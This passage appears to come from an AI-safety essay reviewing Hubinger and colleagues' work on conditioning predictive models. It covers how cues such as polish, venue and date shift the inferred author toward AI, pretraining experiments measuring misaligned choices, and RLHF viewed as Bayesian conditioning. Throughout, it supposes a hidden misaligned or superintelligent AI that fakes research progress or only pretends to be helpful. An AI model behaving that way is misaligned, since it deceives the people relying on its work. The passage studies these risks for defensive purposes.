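Asking for rough notes also doesn't help when the ideas themselves look like an AI's, because it only removes the polish. Desai and colleagues tested models on 50 texts in which people had retold an AI's ideas in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of the texts, Opus 5.5 in 64%, and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. If the requested ideas were 1,000 times as common in AI texts as in human ones, rough notes containing them would still have a 99% chance of being written by an AI.

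Also, the features that suggest AI authorship in articles may not do so in notes. Laubrock trained a simple classifier on several models' internal states to separate human from AI newspaper articles, then applied it to the chat messages. The classifier tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A likelihood ratio measured on essays may therefore be wrong for notes, or even favor the wrong conclusion.

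Naming an edited venue in a request makes polish weaker evidence of an AI author, because clean human prose is common there. This alone lowers the chance of an AI author only to 27%, because the base rate of AI text is still 24%. But many edited venues also publish less AI text. With an AI share of 9%, the figure given earlier for American newspapers, the chance would be about 10%. The best choice is a venue with careful editors and little AI text.

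The predictor also has to assign a high probability to the text coming from the venue. Hubinger and colleagues would like to condition on an article appearing at nytimes.com, which is stronger evidence than the words "New York Times" in a prompt but hard to arrange with current models. Selective venues also publish stronger work, which can itself suggest an AI author. A request for a routine article in a well-edited trade magazine may therefore be safer than one for a breakthrough in a famous journal.

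For a dated request, most of the remaining risk of an AI author comes from wrong dates. In the example, misdated AI texts account for 2.5 percentage points of the 2.6% base rate. Cutting the share of wrong dates from 5% to 1% would lower the chance of an AI author from 10% to about 2%, while removing every AI text actually written before 2022 would hardly change it. Accurate crawl dates would therefore be especially useful.

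In principle, the remedies combine well. Adding an edited venue to the unreliable date lowers the chance to 3%, and asking for rough notes with that date lowers it to 0.7%. But the calculation assumes that the predictor treats the page as genuine. Each added detail can make the request look more like a prompt, so one or two changes are probably better than many.

### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues also consider accepting that it is unsafe to ask a predictor for more than a human would be likely to produce. They hope careful conditioning can raise the safe limit from what a typical person would do to what the most capable group of people could do under ideal conditions. Conditioning can't help beyond that limit, because no human could have written the requested output.

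Asking a model for more than it can do adds risk without improving the output. A request for a complete solution to alignment, for example, makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, whether or not it can write such a solution. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for as much as the model can do and no more, which they call staying at the capability elicitation frontier. One could find this point by writing a series of requests, each describing a less likely situation than the one before, and measuring where the quality of the outputs stops improving.

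Polish should be one of the first things a user drops from a request. In the example, asking for clean prose instead of rough notes raises the chance of an AI author from 7% to 56%, without necessarily improving the ideas. A user could test whether they improve by making the same request in both forms and having experts rate only the ideas. If the polished request produced better ideas, perhaps because careful writers tend to be careful thinkers, the user would have to weigh that benefit against the higher chance of an AI author.

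Giving up polish might even help. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor has to use some of its capacity on details such as synonyms, grammar and formatting. They expect a request that makes the format and tone very clear to leave more capacity for the substance. A request for terse notes in a fixed layout would make both clear, but nobody seems to have tested whether it improves the ideas.

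A user could also ask an easier question, such as how best to condition a predictor, instead of asking for a solution to alignment. Hubinger and colleagues think people are more likely to make progress on that question, so a human author is more plausible. But the user still needs some reason to believe that the predictor is predicting a human author.

Developers could also train a model to predict an output's score before writing it, a design called a decision transformer. Users could then request a particular score instead of the best possible answer, which would help them stay at the frontier. But this also makes it easy to request a score far above anything in the training data, so Hubinger and colleagues consider the design more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning if users are careless.

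The main drawback of asking for less is that some of the model's ability goes unused. Suppose a developer could get a certain amount of safety research from today's model by using it without restrictions, but would need a much more capable model to get the same amount from modest, human-like requests. Waiting for that model could be riskier. Hubinger and colleagues hope that work that humans could do will be enough to make the next generation of models safe, and they don't claim that their approach works at every level of capability.

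### Splitting a task and reusing its outputs

Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting a large task into parts that people could plausibly complete in a short time, and running a separate request for each part in parallel. No part then requires an unlikely amount of progress. But some research has to happen in sequence, because later steps depend on earlier results.

Splitting a request makes the ideas in each part less surprising, but polish is still just as much evidence of an AI author. The risk also adds up over the parts. If each of ten parts has an independent 4% chance of an AI author, the chance that at least one part has an AI author is 34%. At 0.4% each, it is about 4%. So it makes sense to reduce the risk for each part, for example with a reliable date, before running many of them.

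The risks from separate requests may not be independent. A predictor might already assign a very high or very low probability to deceptive AIs existing in the situation that all the requests describe. The outputs would then be either all safe or all unsafe, and running more requests would add little risk. If the risks are independent, users could run several similar requests and take the majority answer, but Hubinger and colleagues note that this only works if a single bad output can't do serious harm.

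They warn strongly against using the output of one request as the input to the next. Suppose the first output is a year's worth of research, and the user presents it to the predictor as existing work. The predictor then has to explain why a year of research appeared overnight, and each further round adds another year to explain. The probability that people did all this research keeps falling, while the probability that a hidden superintelligence faked it stays about the same.

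Suppose the chance of a hidden superintelligence is one in a million, and that it would certainly fake sudden progress if it existed. Suppose also that each round of sudden progress has a 1% chance of happening honestly. After one round, honest people are still 10,000 times as likely an explanation as a superintelligence. After three successive rounds, the two are equally likely. If the three requests had been made in parallel, the odds for each would have stayed at 10,000 to 1 in favor of honest people.

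Hubinger and colleagues add that this can't go on forever, because the predictor will eventually predict, correctly, that a predictor like itself wrote the earlier research. They still consider that dangerous, because the model it predicts as the author may not be aligned.

Evidence from style can build up in the same way if a predictor is good at recognizing its own writing. Suppose each pass leaves a few more AI mannerisms and multiplies the odds of an AI author by 1.5. Ten passes would raise the chance of an AI author from 1% to 37%. A person could remove many of these mannerisms by rewording the text between passes, but Fable 5.2's success with retold AI ideas suggests that the best models could still identify the origin of the ideas.

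In some proposals, a model answers parts of a question, a person combines the answers, and developers train the model on the result. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this training data would actually be AI-generated, so the model would be right to expect an AI author.

Step-by-step reasoning raises a similar problem, because a model's predictions depend on the reasoning it has already written. Hubinger and colleagues expect such reasoning to help partly because it gives the model more computation and partly because it is evidence that the text comes from a good reasoner. As AIs become better reasoners than people, that evidence will also make an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues want the request to specify a human reasoner, but this may reduce performance because the best way to divide up a problem can differ between a model and a person. Describing a person with the model's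 strengths and weaknesses would reduce this loss, but it would also make the "person" sound more like an AI.

### Whether an inferred AI author is dangerous

These precautions may be unnecessary if the AI author that a predictor infers is harmless. Most AI text online presumably comes from ordinary assistants, which people use for tasks like writing blog posts and product descriptions or correcting their own drafts. A predictor that infers that a polished essay was written by an AI should predict more text like that of an ordinary assistant. The user would get an assistant's ideas instead of a person's, which might be disappointing but would not usually be dangerous.

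The best models also seem able to tell familiar assistants apart. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, neither Opus 5.5 nor Gemini 4 Argon got more than 35% right. So a capable predictor should attribute typical chatbot prose to a particular well-known assistant rather than to AI in general, although it may mistake an unfamiliar AI for a familiar one.

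Polish and strong ideas should cause different amounts of concern, as a calculation with three kinds of author shows. Suppose that people wrote 76% of texts, ordinary assistants almost 24%, and a misaligned and much more capable AI 0.01%. Suppose also that both kinds of AI write cleanly 80% of the time and people 20%. Clean prose then raises the chance that the misaligned AI wrote a text only from 0.01% to about 0.02%, because ordinary assistants wrote nearly all the clean AI text.

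Suppose the output is so strong that only one in 100,000 texts by people or ordinary assistants would match it, but half of the dangerous AI's texts would. The chance that the dangerous AI wrote it then rises to 83%. If the text must also be polished, the chance rises to 92%, because polish makes a human author less likely. These numbers are invented, but under almost any similar assumptions, polish mostly suggests an ordinary assistant, while exceptional strength can suggest the dangerous AI. The benign-author objection is therefore quite convincing for modest requests but much weaker for the ambitious safety research that Hubinger and colleagues most want.

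A model may not predict good behavior even from an ordinary AI author, because its expectations about AIs come partly from what people write about them. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

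The researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in more than 4,000 scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
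|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that text about well-behaved AIs can make a model predict better behavior from an AI. The evidence that text about misaligned AIs makes a model predict worse behavior is weaker. Adding that text had a small effect in the scenarios it covered and none in new ones, and after post-training, the model trained on it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary data. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 45% may partly reflect random choices by a small model.

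Language models wrote both sets of synthetic documents, and the sets were about the same size, so the difference between 51% and 9% must come from what the documents described, not from AI authorship. The experiment doesn't test whether AI-written text affects a model's conduct when it is about unrelated subjects, as most of it on the web is. A fifth model trained on the same amount of AI-written text about, say, gardening would have tested this.

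These results suggest making predicted AI authors safer instead of avoiding them. Adding the documents about aligned AIs only in the last 10% of base-model training produced most of the improvement, and the training changes lowered average scores on ability tests by at most 4 percentage points. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related method, SafeLM, which rewrites unsafe documents as safer ones and marks harmful content with a special token that can steer the model later.

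A user can try something similar in a request, for example by including news that all the major developers have adopted a safer way of building AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a useful backup in case the predictor still infers an AI author. They wouldn't rely on it, because the user would need to know which methods are safe. If the predictor were certain that the method in the news didn't work, it would treat the story as a sign of a mistake or manipulation.

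### Whether trained assistants still predict

Most people use assistants, not base models, and reinforcement learning may have turned an assistant into something other than a predictor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward outputs that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that the resulting model is still a predictor, but now predicts text that would earn a high rating. They find this plausible but are uncertain. If it is false, changing the author described in a prompt may not change the model's objective.

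The best theoretical support comes from work by Korbak and colleagues, which Hubinger and colleagues discuss. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. In the ideal case, training then leads to

$$P_{\text{trained}}(x) \propto P_{\text{original}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting point and the reward as the evidence. A strong penalty means a small update, and without any penalty the model would treat the reward as absolute truth.

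If the formula holds, rewarding polish is a way of conditioning on it. Suppose that raters' preference for clean text multiplies its probability by four relative to text with errors. Under the earlier assumptions, the share of AI-like outputs would rise from 24% to 40%, even if the raters never considered authorship. As the preference grew stronger, the share would approach 56%, its value for clean text alone.

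Actual training deviates from this ideal. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs much less varied than the formula implies. Hubinger and colleagues also describe two ways a predictor could become an agent with its own goals. Training could repurpose the machinery the model uses to predict goal-directed people, or an agent with a simple goal could be easier to learn than a predictor with a complicated condition. They suggest mixing ordinary pre-training into reinforcement learning as a partial safeguard against the first.

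Even if an assistant is still a predictor, its developers may not know what it predicts. The same rewarded answers could come from a helpful AI or from an AI that only pretends to be helpful. Developers usually train assistants to present themselves as AIs, so the predicted author is often already an AI, however polished the prose. The author could again be either a human or an AI when a user has an assistant write as someone else, for instance by continuing a historian's essay.

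Some evidence supports Marks and colleagues' argument that assistants still draw on predicted characters. *Story Imprinting* interprets the transfer of traits from human characters to assistants as a sign that a model's representations of the two overlap. In *The Assistant Axis*, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its usual assistant character during a conversation with a simulated user in distress. Context therefore probably still affects whom an assistant imitates, but these findings don't show that polish or a date has this effect.

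Laubrock offers the most relevant comparison because it tested how the same models judged authorship before and after post-training. After post-training, the models' internal states held nearly the same information about a text's author as they read it, but the models used that information differently. On average, their answers became worse at separating human from AI texts. Laubrock also added about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news articles to one model's fine-tuning data. That model's answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became worse than chance for chat messages.

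A small change in training can therefore reverse a model's prediction about whether a human or an AI wrote the same prose. If a developer finds that rough notes or an early date keep a base model predicting human authors, they would have to repeat the test on the finished assistant and after each later round of training.
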